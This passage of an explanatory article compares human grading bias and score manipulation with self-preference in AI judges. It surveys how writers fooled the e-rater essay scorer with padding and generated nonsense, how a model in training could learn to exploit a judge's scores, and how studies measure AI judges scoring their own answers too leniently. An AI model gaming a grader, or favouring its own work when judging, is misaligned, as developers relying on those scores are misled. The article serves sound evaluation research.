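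Some of the favouritism depended on the teacher's own group, much like an AI judge's preference for its own model family. On the vague scale, white teachers were about 8 points less likely to rate the Dashawn version at grade level or above, while teachers of colour showed no such gap. Female teachers showed a gap of 7 points and male teachers almost none. Quinn calls these comparisons exploratory. He also measured the teachers' racial attitudes, using direct questions and a timed test of implicit associations that 675 teachers completed properly. Neither measure predicted who would grade the two versions differently, so a school probably could not have used them to identify biased graders.

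### Teachers who lifted scores over the pass mark

A rubric failed on a large scale in the New York Regents Examinations. Public high school students in New York have to pass these exams in five core subjects to graduate, usually with at least 65 out of 100. Until 2012, teachers at the students' own schools graded the exams. They had an answer key for the multiple-choice questions and detailed instructions for the written ones. Two teachers independently scored each essay from 1 to 4, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than a point. The graders then used a chart to convert the points into the final score, so they could work out how many points a student needed to pass.

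Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, analysed about 1.6 million of these exams taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010. Under honest grading, the number of students at each score should form a smooth curve. They fitted a curve to the scores away from the cutoffs and compared it with the actual numbers near them. Fewer students than the curve predicted scored just below a cutoff, and more scored at or just above it. They estimated that teachers raised 44% of the scores that would have fallen just short, or about 6% of all exams. Andrews (2016) reported for Stanford that students were 14 times as likely to get a 65 as a 64 on the history exam.

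The teachers seem to have added most of the extra points where the instructions left room for judgment. On the English exam, one more point on an essay typically added four points to the final score, enough to turn a 63 into a 67. Dee and colleagues found that teachers raised scores more in English and social studies than in mathematics and science, where multiple-choice questions counted for more. But scores on a 2001 chemistry exam made up entirely of multiple-choice questions still jumped at the cutoffs, though by less. Because an answer key leaves almost no room for judgment, some graders must have been willing to overrule it or alter an answer.

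Pressure to show results does not explain well why teachers raised near-miss scores. They raised about 60% of these scores in 2001 and 2002, before the city and federal governments began judging schools by their results, and 42% in 2008 to 2010. Schools that the city graded D or F raised 43%, and schools graded A or B raised 42%. In a randomised experiment that tied teachers' pay to results, schools with the bonus raised slightly fewer scores than schools without it.

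Which teachers did the grading mattered more. A school's earlier rate of lifting scores in a subject predicted its later rate where the same teachers stayed, but hardly at all where they had all left. Dee and colleagues conclude that many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. They reached this explanation largely by eliminating others, because the data don't record teachers' motives. Students with poor behaviour or many absences received this help less often.

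A lifted score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. But it lowered the chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, perhaps because the student moved on without learning the basics.

A state rule meant to catch grading mistakes had made the manipulation worse. It required schools to score mathematics and science exams a second time if the first result was between 60 and 64, so it caught mistakes that had made students fail but not those that had let them pass. When the state banned this re-scoring in 2011, manipulation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading at central sites. The two reforms changed who graded and when, and did not rely on a better rubric.

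### Why a motive can defeat a rubric

The teachers in Quinn's study probably did not intend to mark a Black child down. The vague scale left them to decide what "grade level" meant, and a stereotype could influence that decision without their noticing. A rubric that described each level left them less to decide. The Regents graders, by contrast, knew which result they wanted, and a description of what an essay needs for a score of 3 can't make a grader want to give the correct score.

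The two kinds of favouritism also respond differently to the number of criteria. The effect of an unconscious bias depends, as before, on the share of verdicts in doubt. A grader who wants a student to pass may need only one extra point and can look for it anywhere in the exam. If each of n criteria has a chance d of being borderline, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one borderline criterion = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

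The table compares this with a slight bias that raises the pass rate on borderline criteria from 50% to 70%, as in the earlier example.

| Criteria | Chance that each is borderline | Average gain from a slight bias | Chance that a motivated grader finds an opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2 points out of 100 | 65% |
| 20 | 10% | 2 points out of 100 | 88% |
| 20 | 5% | 1 point out of 100 | 64% |

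Halving the number of borderline verdicts halves the effect of the slight bias, but a motivated grader with twenty criteria still finds at least one borderline verdict to exploit 64% of the time. A longer list makes one easier to find. It also makes each one worth fewer points, which protects students' scores in general but matters little for a student who is one point short.

No experiment has compared the two cases directly. The teachers in Quinn's study graded one short text by a child they didn't know, with nothing at stake, while the Regents graders worked on long exams by students at their own school. Any of these differences could explain why the rubric appeared to work in one case but not the other. A proper test would give the same teachers vague and clear rubrics and tell some of them that the student needs the grade to graduate.

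### Students who write to the criteria

Students often see the rubric before they write, and some education researchers think this harms the writing. In *Writing to the Rubric* (1999), Linda Mabry argued that standard rubrics in American state tests standardise the writing as well as the scoring. If a rubric rewards a clear opening, three supporting reasons and a conclusion, teachers will teach that formula, and students will follow it even when they have nothing to say.

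Harry Torrance (2007) reached a similar view from research on colleges and workplace training in England. Tutors there explained the criteria in detail, commented on drafts and coached students until the work met the standard. This helped more students succeed, but Torrance thought complying with the criteria had begun to replace learning, because students could pass by following instructions about what to include.

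Sadler (2009) objected to fixed criteria even if nobody games them. An experienced grader sometimes finds a piece of work brilliant although it isn't outstanding on any one criterion, or mediocre although it does well on all of them. Sadler argued that a longer list can't solve this, because the quality that matters most in a particular piece may be one that nobody thought to list. Suppose the parent in the fever example had mentioned giving the child an aspirin that morning. A reply that explained what to do about that dose would be much better than one that only warned against aspirin, but it would earn no extra points on the checklist.

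In *A Critical Review of the Arguments Against the Use of Rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) collected such criticisms and found little empirical support for most of them. Many critics relied on personal experience or conceptual arguments. Some treated problems with high-stakes tests as problems with rubrics in general, although a teacher using a rubric to give feedback on a draft is quite different from a state using one to decide who graduates.

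The reply shows that the criticisms lack proof, but they may still be right. The distinction between feedback and high-stakes tests also matters for AI, because a model in rubric-based training is much more like a student taking a high-stakes test. The score determines which habits the training strengthens, and there is no teacher to notice when an answer meets every criterion but is still poor.

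Studies in which rubrics improve students' work often can't show whether the students understood the subject better or learned what the grader would look for. Howell (2011) compared two sections of a university course on juvenile delinquency, with 80 students in all. The section that received the rubric with its assignment did better, but either explanation would account for higher grades on that assignment.

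Andrade and Du (2005) interviewed 14 trainee teachers in groups and found that they used rubrics to work out what the teacher expected, plan their work and check it. Some read only the descriptions of A and B work, and some saw the rubric as a way to give teachers what they want. Aiming at the rubric can still teach a student to argue if the teacher wants a sound argument and the rubric describes one accurately. It becomes a problem when writing that takes less effort and lacks a sound argument also fits the description. To detect this, a researcher would need graders who haven't seen the rubric and judge the work by a different standard.

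### Writers who set out to fool essay-scoring software

Gaming is easier to see in essay-scoring software, because people have deliberately tried to fool it. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, developed a program called e-rater to score the test's essays. The program measured features such as grammar, vocabulary, organisation and length, and combined them using weights that ETS had chosen to predict human scores, but it did not understand the essays.

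In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people to fool e-rater, an automated essay scorer. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for, and wrote essays that they expected it to score too high or too low. Two trained human readers also scored the essays, without knowing what each writer had intended.

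Of 30 attempts to get an undeservedly high score, 26 worked. In eight of those, e-rater's score was at least two points above the human average on a six-point scale. The most effective method was to repeat the same paragraphs several times, sometimes with a few words changed. Other writers rambled or used faulty logic but included the right vocabulary and complex sentences. Attempts to get an undeservedly low score worked only 10 times out of 24. The underrated essays included some with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions, according to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement in which NCTE, an American association of English teachers, opposed such software.

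Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) evaluated e-rater on more than 750,000 GRE essays. On the task of arguing a position, the correlation between e-rater's scores and a human reader's was on average 0.06 higher than the correlation between two human readers' scores. On the essays that Powers and colleagues collected, the two readers' scores correlated at 0.82, while e-rater's correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and 0.37. Powers and colleagues tested an earlier version of e-rater, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a scorer can do very well on essays by people who are just trying to write well and badly on essays by people who know how it works.

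Long essays by honest writers are often good, but length becomes a weak basis for grading when writers pad their essays to score higher. Ramineni and colleagues looked at essays that exceeded the 800-word limit of e-rater, ETS's automated scorer. Many had top marks, including 74% of those between 800 and 1,000 words on the task of analysing an argument, so ETS raised the limit to 1,000.

Les Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT and a prominent critic of automated scoring, worked with three students to build BABEL, a program that turns up to three keywords into pages of nonsense. A typical sentence is "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) reports that he submitted 38 of these essays to a practice website that used e-rater. None scored below 4 out of 6, and 16 received a 6. All but two of those 16 had between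 950 and 999 words. By contrast, early essay-scoring programs gave Lincoln's 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s.

ETS later taught e-rater to flag essays from BABEL. Perelman replied that no student could use BABEL in an exam, and that the flag would not catch students who pad their essays and memorise rare words. He also pointed out that the new version still gave many of the flagged essays a 4 or a 5, so the flag did not correct the scoring that had rewarded them.

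Real candidates may have exploited the same weakness. On some GRE essays, e-rater scored candidates from China up to 0.6 standard deviations higher than human readers did. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be teaching students to memorise long passages, which a human reader would recognise as slightly off topic but e-rater would reward as well-written prose. On the argument task, e-rater scored African American candidates up to 0.18 standard deviations lower than human readers did, which Perelman attributes to its ability to detect non-standard verb forms. The high average agreement between e-rater and human readers had concealed both differences.

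ETS responded by using e-rater only as a check. If its score was within half a point of the human reader's, the human score counted. If not, a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores. The researchers expected 41% to 47% of essays to need that second reading. This still saved money, and padding an essay to raise its e-rater score could no longer raise the grade unless it also impressed a human reader.

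### What carries over to AI judges

Some of these weaknesses are specific to the old software. A language model can follow an argument and would probably recognise BABEL's essays as nonsense, so a writer would need something more sensible to fool it, such as a plausible list of medical precautions that ignores the patient's problem. But the difference between ordinary and adversarial essays matters for any grader. A developer who checks an AI judge against human experts on ordinary answers learns little about how it will grade answers from a model that has trained on its scores.

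Training also gives a model far more practice than the people who attacked e-rater had. They had a description of the program and wrote a few essays each. A model in training may never see the rubric, but it can write thousands of answers and receive a score for each. If repeated paragraphs earn points, it can learn to repeat paragraphs without understanding why they score well. Students, by contrast, usually have reasons to write well besides the grade, such as being interested in the subject or not wanting to embarrass themselves in front of a teacher.

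*LLM Judges as Raters* measured a halo effect in AI judges, so the effect carries over from people in some form. It is easier to study in AI judges. A teacher can't forget an essay after grading it, so Quinn could not swap the order of his two scales without the rubric influencing the vague rating. But a researcher can give each version of an answer and each rubric to a fresh copy of an AI judge. The judge can also grade each criterion in a separate request, which keeps earlier verdicts from influencing later ones, though any impression created by the answer itself would remain.

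The teachers' motive is harder to apply to AI judges, because nothing in the research on schools suggests that an AI judge wants its own answers to pass as a teacher wants a student to graduate. Self-preference could arise without such a motive, for instance because a judge finds its own way of explaining things clearer. If so, it resembles the bias in Quinn's experiment, and a clearer rubric should help. If a judge did aim at a particular result, separate requests would offer some protection because the judge, unlike the Regents graders, would not see the total or know which answers were close to a pass mark.

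Schools often grade anonymously to prevent bias, and Quinn's experiment varied only a name. Removing names may do less for AI judges, which might recognise or prefer their own style of writing. In New York's final reform, teachers with no connection to the students took over grading the Regents exams. This has a closer equivalent in AI grading, which is to use a judge from an unrelated model family. But the boundaries between model families are blurry, so such a judge may be less independent than those teachers were.

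## Ways to tell self-preference from real quality

Quinn showed teachers the same piece of writing with different names in it, so any gap in the grades had to come from the name. That design can't measure an AI judge's preference for its own writing, because another model's answer has different content and may be better or worse. Measures of self-preference therefore need an outside standard of quality, and they differ mainly in where that standard comes from.

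In an invented example, models X, Y and Z each answer a question and then grade all three answers out of 10. Human experts grade the answers too.

| Grader | Answer by X | Answer by Y | Answer by Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Judge X | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Judge Y | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Judge Z | 8 | 9 | 7 |

Judge X is strict, but least strict with its own answer. Judge Y agrees with the experts, except that it gives its own answer one extra point. Judge Z gives every answer one point too many, so it is lenient but doesn't favour itself.

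### Own-answer win rate

The simplest measure counts how often a judge prefers its own answer:

own-answer win rate = comparisons in which the judge prefers its own answer ÷ all comparisons that include its own answer

Judges X and Y both have a win rate of 100% for their own answers, and judge Z has a win rate of 0%. The experts also put judge Y's answer first both times, but they put judge X's first only once. The win rate doesn't show this difference because it combines quality with bias. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the eight judges as a group also ranked its answers first 69% of the time.

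A low win rate doesn't rule out self-preference. If a weak model's outputs are better in 15% of comparisons, but the model picks them in 30% when it is the judge, it has doubled its own win rate.

### The gap from a trusted score

An obvious correction is to subtract what the answer deserved:

gap = judge's score for its own answer − trusted score for the same answer

With the experts as the trusted source, the gap is −1 for judge X and +1 for judges Y and Z. The gap therefore fails to show the strict judge's favouritism and wrongly suggests that the lenient judge favours itself. Win rates avoid this problem because a judge that must pick one of two answers can't be lenient to both.

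Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, built their measure on win rates. They assume that a judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the difference in quality between the two answers, b is the judge's undeserved favour, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. An unbiased judge would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ). The measure is the average difference:

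gap in win rate = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

This removes most, but not all, of the effect of quality. With a favour of b = 0.5, the gap is 12 percentage points when the answers are equally good (δ = 0) but only 2 points when the judge's own answer is far better (δ = 3). Two judges with the same favour can therefore show very different gaps if one is compared with models closer to it in quality.

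For the trusted win rate, Chen, Wang and colleagues combined the verdicts of three AI judges from other families: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 500 examples each of general instructions, German-to-English translation and questions that invite false answers. Every judge saw each pair in both orders. The results for Qwen2.5-72B show why the correction is needed. It gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B's, lower than the trusted panel's 54.5%. Comparing its verdict only with Llama's, which was 50.0% for the same answers, would suggest mild favouritism.

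They also found much smaller gaps in large models. Against the same opponent, the gap was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. They concluded that large models are less biased, but large models are also better judges, and a formula in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* makes it possible to see what that alone would do:

gap = (share of pairs it should lose × how often it picks itself there) − (share of pairs it should win × how often it rejects itself there)

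Suppose a tiny model should win 5% of its comparisons but judges them by flipping a coin. Its gap, which is its undeserved wins minus its undeserved losses, is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45, or 45 points, even though it has no self-preference. The smallest Qwen model seems to have been close to this case, since *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* found that it picked its own inferior answers about half the time and other models' inferior answers just as often. A gap of zero can also hide many errors, because undeserved wins and undeserved losses cancel out.

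### What happens when answers share one style

Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested whether writing style explains part of the gap. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one shared style, either "attractive" or humorous, and removed DeepSeek-V3 from the trusted panel. In the attractive style, the gap fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. In the humorous style, it fell from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.0 to 1.2 for Qwen2.5-72B. With 500 questions, the changes in the two large models could easily be due to chance, but the 11.5-point fall for Llama-3.1-8B is much harder to attribute to chance.

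So style probably contributes, but the rewriting may also have changed quality, for instance by making a weak model's clumsy answers clearer. The researchers compared numerical representations of the texts to check that the rewrites kept the original meaning, but two texts can mean the same thing and differ in quality.

In a related test, the researchers varied the judges' training. The standard chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had gaps of 6.1 and 7.6 points when paired with each other. When the researchers trained the base versions of both models on the same conversations, the gaps were 2.1 and 1.1 points. Models with the same training presumably write and judge more alike, and the experiment can't show which of the two reduced the gaps.

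### Right and wrong reasons to prefer oneself

On problems with known answers, no panel is needed. Chen, Wei and colleagues had eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own solutions with those of seven fixed opponents, from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The tasks were mathematics, multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge, and short programs. From the cases where exactly one solution was correct, the researchers calculated two rates:

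justified share = times the judge picked its own correct solution ÷ times it picked its own solution

harmful rate = times the judge picked its own wrong solution ÷ times its own solution was wrong

Models that solved more problems also preferred their own answers more, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three tasks. They were also better judges, so much of this preference was justified. For the largest Qwen and Llama models, the justified share was 95% to 97% in mathematics and 81% to 89% on the other two tasks. But the harmful rate was also high. For Qwen2.5-72B, it was 73% on the knowledge questions and 86% in mathematics.

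The justified share is weaker evidence of fair judging than it seems. A judge that always picked its own solution without reading anything would have a justified share equal to the share of these cases in which its solution was the correct one. If the two published rates for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics held against every opponent, its own solution was correct in at least 96% of the cases. Always picking itself would therefore have produced a justified share of at least 96%, so the high figure mostly reflects the model's skill at mathematics.

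The harmful rate has a different weakness because it can count a judge's error as self-preference. A judge that calculates 14 when the correct answer is 12 will tend to favor any solution that reaches 14, whoever wrote it. The harmful rate fell when judges were asked to reason step by step before the verdict, and it was lower still for models trained for long reasoning. Either less bias or better detection of their own mistakes could explain these drops.

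### A baseline from other models' answers

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* adds a control for this. It takes the cases where the judge's own answer is worse than a rival's, and replaces the judge's answer with one from another model that is also worse than the same rival's. The measure is

excess = chance of picking its own losing answer − chance of picking another model's losing answer

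Suppose the judge prefers its own wrong solution to the correct one 60% of the time, and other models' wrong solutions to the correct one 45% of the time. The excess is 15 points, and the other 45 reflect how easily wrong solutions fool it in general. The estimate that uncertainty explains roughly 90% of measured self-preference comes from applying this control to four earlier studies, including those by both Chen teams.

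The method is meant to compare answers of equal quality, but it only ensures that both are worse than the same competing answer. One wrong solution may have an error only in the last line while another is nonsense, and a judge that prefers the first isn't biased. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge, and got consistent though noisier results.

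That stricter match affects what counts as self-preference. Because the baseline contains the same mistake as the judge's own solution, a judge that accepts any solution with that mistake may show no excess. Such a judge doesn't specially favor its own work, but it still can't be trusted to grade it. A developer who wants to know whether a model's score is inflated may care more about the harmful rate than the excess. The excess is more useful for finding out why the score is inflated, or whether hiding the author's style would help.

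Strong models also leave few failures to study. For Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics, the comparison rested on 20 problems.

### The overestimation ratio

For checklists, Pombal and colleagues adapted the harmful rate to single criteria. They take the criteria that an answer fails and count how often the judge passes them anyway:

overestimation ratio = share of its own failed criteria that the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it passes

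A ratio of 1 means that the judge is as lenient with its own outputs as with those of other models, and a ratio of 2 means that it is twice as lenient with its own. Dividing cancels out general leniency, so a judge like Z would not be flagged for self-preference. The denominator leaves out models from the judge's own family, because a judge that also favours them would otherwise look fairer than it is. For family preference, the numerator uses the relatives' failed criteria instead.

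A ratio can be large even when the bias barely changes the score. Suppose judge P wrongly passes 0.2% of the criteria that its own answers fail and 0.01% of those that other models' answers fail, while judge Q wrongly passes 60% and 40%. The ratio is 20 for judge P and 1.5 for judge Q. If an answer fails a fifth of its criteria and all criteria have equal weight, favouritism adds 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.04 points out of 100 for judge P and 0.2 × 20 = 4 points for judge Q. Judge Q distorts the score about a hundred times as much, despite its much smaller ratio.

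Small rates also make the ratio unstable, since one or two more errors on other models' answers can halve it. In one subset of programming tests, Pombal and colleagues calculated a ratio of 92.5 with a 95% confidence interval from 30 to 6,939. But a large ratio can also reflect a large bias. GPT-5's ratio of 20 across all the programming tests came from rates of 38% and 1.9%. Readers need both rates, and the number of failures behind them, to tell a large bias from an unstable ratio.

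At the other extreme, a very lenient judge can't get a high ratio. If it passes 80% of other models' failed criteria, it can pass at most 100% of its own, so its ratio can't exceed 1.25. And because the measure counts only undeserved passes, a judge that rejects good work by other models can still have a ratio of 1.

The ratio also assumes that all failures are equally easy to spot. A strong model's failures are often subtler than a weak model's, so a fair judge may miss more of them. Comparing models of similar ability, or only the criteria that both models failed, reduces this problem.

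### Ranks instead of scores

Ansari and colleagues hold the answer fixed and change the judge. Every judge ranks all the answers, with 1 as the best rank, and the measure is

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the outside judges − rank from the answer's own judge

Because every judge ranks the same text, neither the answer's quality nor a judge's strictness with points affects Answer Rank Bias. In the invented table, judges Y and Z both rank X's answer second and judge X ranks it first, so judge X's Answer Rank Bias is 2 − 1 = +1. Judge X therefore favours itself by rank, even though its gap from the experts was −1, which means it scored itself too harshly.

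Rank is the better guide here, because judge X marked the other two answers down even more than its own. Scores and ranks also conflict for real judges. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own medical answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than outside judges did, but ranked them 2.2 places higher.

A less obvious flaw of ranks is that one judge's self-preference can raise another judge's Answer Rank Bias. Judge Y's is +0.5, because Y and judge Z rank Y's answer first but judge X ranks it second. Y would have ranked its answer first even without the extra point, as the experts did, so the half place comes entirely from judge X, which pushed Y's answer down to put its own on top. When several judges favour themselves, even a perfectly fair judge can therefore seem to favour itself.

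Ranks also don't show how large a preference is. A judge can move its own answer up three places by adding a tenth of a point when the scores are close, but it can add two points and still leave its answer in last place when that answer is far behind.

### A regression that allows for strictness

Spiliopoulou and colleagues keep the scores and estimate each judge's habits separately. Leaving out a term that adjusts for the quality being graded, such as completeness or helpfulness, their equation is

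judge's score = a + s + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if a relative wrote it) + error

Here a is a baseline common to all judges, s is how generous this judge is overall, β is how closely its scores follow human scores, γ is its self-preference bias, and λ is its family preference. The equation estimates the score the judge would normally give an answer with the same human rating, and γ is how much the judge adds to that score when the answer is its own.

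In the invented table, judge X gave 5 to an answer that the experts rated 8, and 4 to one that they rated 6. On that pattern, its own answer, which the experts rated 7, should get 4.5, but judge X gave it 6, so γ is +1.5. The same calculation gives +1 for judge Y and 0 for judge Z. Of these measures, only this one describes all three judges correctly, though the task is easy with three answers and no noise.

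In the study, nine models each answered 596 prompts and graded all 5,364 answers. Three trained people also graded each answer on six qualities. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human grades warranted. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B graded its own answers more harshly than others', mainly on faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

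The effects were small, around 0.02 where average scores mostly lay between 0.9 and 1.0, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about the same amount. The results were similar when the researchers controlled for length, used a different kind of regression or removed the two weakest models' answers.

The main threat to these estimates is noise in the human grades. All three human graders gave the same grade 81% of the time, but most grades were high, and agreement corrected for chance averaged only 0.28. If the human grades miss some real differences in quality, the regression can't fully adjust for them. A judge that correctly grades its own answers higher than people did will then seem biased. This error would tend to make the strongest models look biased, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest in the study. Llama's negative result on faithfulness is harder to explain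 this way.

The method also assumes that, apart from self-preference, judges and people prefer the same things. If a judge favours long answers more than people do and its own answers are short, that bias can cancel out its self-preference and bring γ close to zero.

### When the reference is made of AI judges

Many studies use a judge panel instead of human grades. The measured gap is then roughly

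measured gap = judge's favour for the answer − panel's favour for the same answer

Suppose a judge gives its own answers 8 undeserved points because it favors bulleted lists and confident summaries. If the panel also favors them and gives the same answers 6 undeserved points, the study will measure a bias of only 2 points. If the panel is biased against these features, the study will overstate the judge's bias.

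Chen, Wang and colleagues compared their panel's judgments with people's on 100 instructions. The panel gave Llama-3.1-70B a win rate of 66% against the 8B version, and people gave it 63%. But the panel and people picked the same winner on only 74 of the 100 instructions, so the similar totals partly reflect errors that cancelled out. The 3-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, which is larger than the gaps the study found for most large models. Both sets of answers also came from Llama models, so the check couldn't show whether the panel favors Llama's style or Qwen's. Spiliopoulou and colleagues offer some reassurance, because their main results held when they replaced the human grades with grades from AI judges of another family.

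Judges from different families do share errors, however. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every model had failed according to software checks, and found that judges from five families agreed with one another more than chance would explain. Because the correct verdict was always the same, the extra agreement must have come from shared mistakes. On HealthBench, where software can't check the answers, the researchers used a five-family panel as the reference. GPT-oss-120B, a member of that panel, had an apparently fair ratio of 1.00. Its ratio rose to 1.26 when they rebuilt the panel without its family.

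## Self-preference measured criterion by criterion

Pombal and colleagues tested whether judges still favour themselves when every criterion is a yes-or-no question. Twelve models from 2025 wrote answers, and each then graded the answers of all twelve. The models were GPT-5 and the openly available GPT-oss-120B from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout from Meta, and three sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. In the main experiments, the judge received an answer and a single criterion, and returned true or false.

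Two of the three benchmarks have criteria that software can check. IFEval has 541 prompts with 834 instructions, such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and the researchers used each hidden test as a criterion, for a total of 5,685 across 177 problems. Software can't check the criteria in the third benchmark, HealthBench, so the researchers used the majority vote of five AI judges as the reference.

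A criterion that software can check may still be hard for a language model to judge. A model reading a long answer can overlook a comma that a script would catch, and it is often hard to tell whether a program will pass a test just by reading it. So even though the correct verdicts in the first two benchmarks are certain, a model can still get them wrong.

### Small ratios on simple instructions

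On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had an overestimation ratio above 1, meaning that they wrongly passed failed criteria more often in their own outputs than in those of unrelated models. Eight ratios lay between 1.03 and 1.15, and the full range was 0.98 (Claude Sonnet) to 1.47 (GPT-5). Pombal and colleagues count only two as statistically significant. The larger of these was 1.30, for Qwen 235B, which passed 80% of its own failures and 62% of other models'. That amounts to about 12 undeserved passes in 834 instructions, or 1.4 points out of 100.

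GPT-5's higher ratio, 1.47, is not significant because GPT-5 failed only 32 instructions. When grading itself, it wrongly passed 7 of them, roughly two more than the 5 or so it would have passed at the rate it applied to unrelated models. Gemma 4B passed 99% of its own failures and 96% of other models' failures, so its ratio could not have gone above 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own.

IFEval is therefore weak evidence either way, though other work also suggests that the bias is small on tasks like this. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) reports little or no bias in four models that revised text to meet checkable instructions. On IFEval, the average ratio fell when Pombal and colleagues dropped the criteria on which judges often disagreed. This fits the theory that self-preference arises only when the verdict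 is in doubt, but dropping those criteria also makes the benchmark easier.

### Comparing answers did the damage

The nine open models also graded IFEval answers in other formats, and this comes closest to testing whether a checklist reduces favouritism. The judge saw the same criteria in every format. With the fever checklist, a judge would have done one of the following: graded the five criteria in five separate requests; graded them in a single request, with a verdict on each; read all five and returned only a total, such as "3/5"; or read them beside two replies and named the reply that met them better. The researchers ran each pairwise comparison with the replies in both orders and counted it as a tie if the judge's choice changed.

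The study compared the formats on pairs in which one answer was truly worse, counting how often the judge rated the worse answer equal or better. It then divided the judge's rate of this error for its own answers by its rate for unrelated models' answers. Pairwise comparison was much more biased than checklist grading. Direct scoring, the "3/5" format, was about as biased as the checklist. Giving the judge one criterion at a time led to slightly more bias than giving it the whole list.

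So the gain came from not comparing answers, and splitting the grade into separate verdicts added nothing noticeable. Asking about each criterion in a separate request did not make the judge fairer. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a judge to explain away a failure in its own answer.

They also suggest that pairwise comparison does badly because a judge can more easily tell which answer is its own when it sees both. Alternatively, any irrelevant preference, whether or not it concerns authorship, may have more influence when answers are compared directly. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added features that judges like but that don't improve an answer. These flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. Comparison may be less harmful when it covers one quality at a time. Yang, Hu and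 colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, use pairwise choices of this kind as a remedy for self-preference in direct scoring.

The format experiment has three limits. A judge that returns "3/5" has read the criteria and counted them, so it is nearly using a checklist already, and a plain mark out of ten might be more biased. The researchers also left out GPT-5 and the Claude models to save money, so the ordering may not hold for them. And because every format included the criteria, the experiment can't show how the judges would behave without them. Ansari and colleagues conclude from the study and their own results that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference. The IFEval results alone don't support so broad a conclusion, since they show only that some bias remains when the criteria are clear.

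### A judge that is 97% accurate and favours itself

The ratios were much larger on LiveCodeBench, where eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. The table shows some of them. Its last column estimates how many points out of 100 the favouritism adds to the judge's own score. This is the difference between the two pass rates multiplied by the share of tests that the judge's own programs failed.

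| Judge | Accuracy | Own failed tests it passed | Unrelated models' failed tests it passed | Ratio | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 2.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 20% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 4B | 67% | 29% | 13% | 2.21 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 95% | 30% | 17% | 1.78 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku | 92% | 38% | 22% | 1.71 | 2.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 78% | 58% | 1.34 | 7.3 |
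| Gemma 12B | 74% | 60% | 61% | 0.97 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 235B | 65% | 6% | 8% | 0.83 | −0.2 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku passed the same share of their own failures. Their ratios differ so much because GPT-5 caught 98% of unrelated models' failures, while Haiku caught 78%. GPT-5's ratio of 20 therefore reflects both how often it passes its own failures and how rarely it passes those of unrelated models. Llama 4 Maverick has a modest ratio but adds more than three times as many points to its own score.

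GPT-5 could be so accurate overall because its own programs failed only 337 of the 5,685 tests. It wrongly passed 128 of those failures, less than 0.2% of the roughly 68,000 verdicts it gave. A developer who chose a judge by overall accuracy would pick GPT-5 and have no reason to suspect that it grades its own programs too leniently.

The published 95% confidence interval for its ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow. Pombal and colleagues resampled individual verdicts, but a judge's errors on one question are often related, so Zhu recommends calculating such intervals by question. With about 32 tests per problem, a few misunderstood problems could account for most of GPT-5's 128 errors. Even so, the interval would have to be far wider to include 1.

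### Were GPT-5's own failures just harder to spot?

GPT-5's failures were harder to grade than most models'. Of its failed tests, 65% were on programs that the twelve judges graded with less than 70% accuracy on average, compared with 19% for Gemma 4B.

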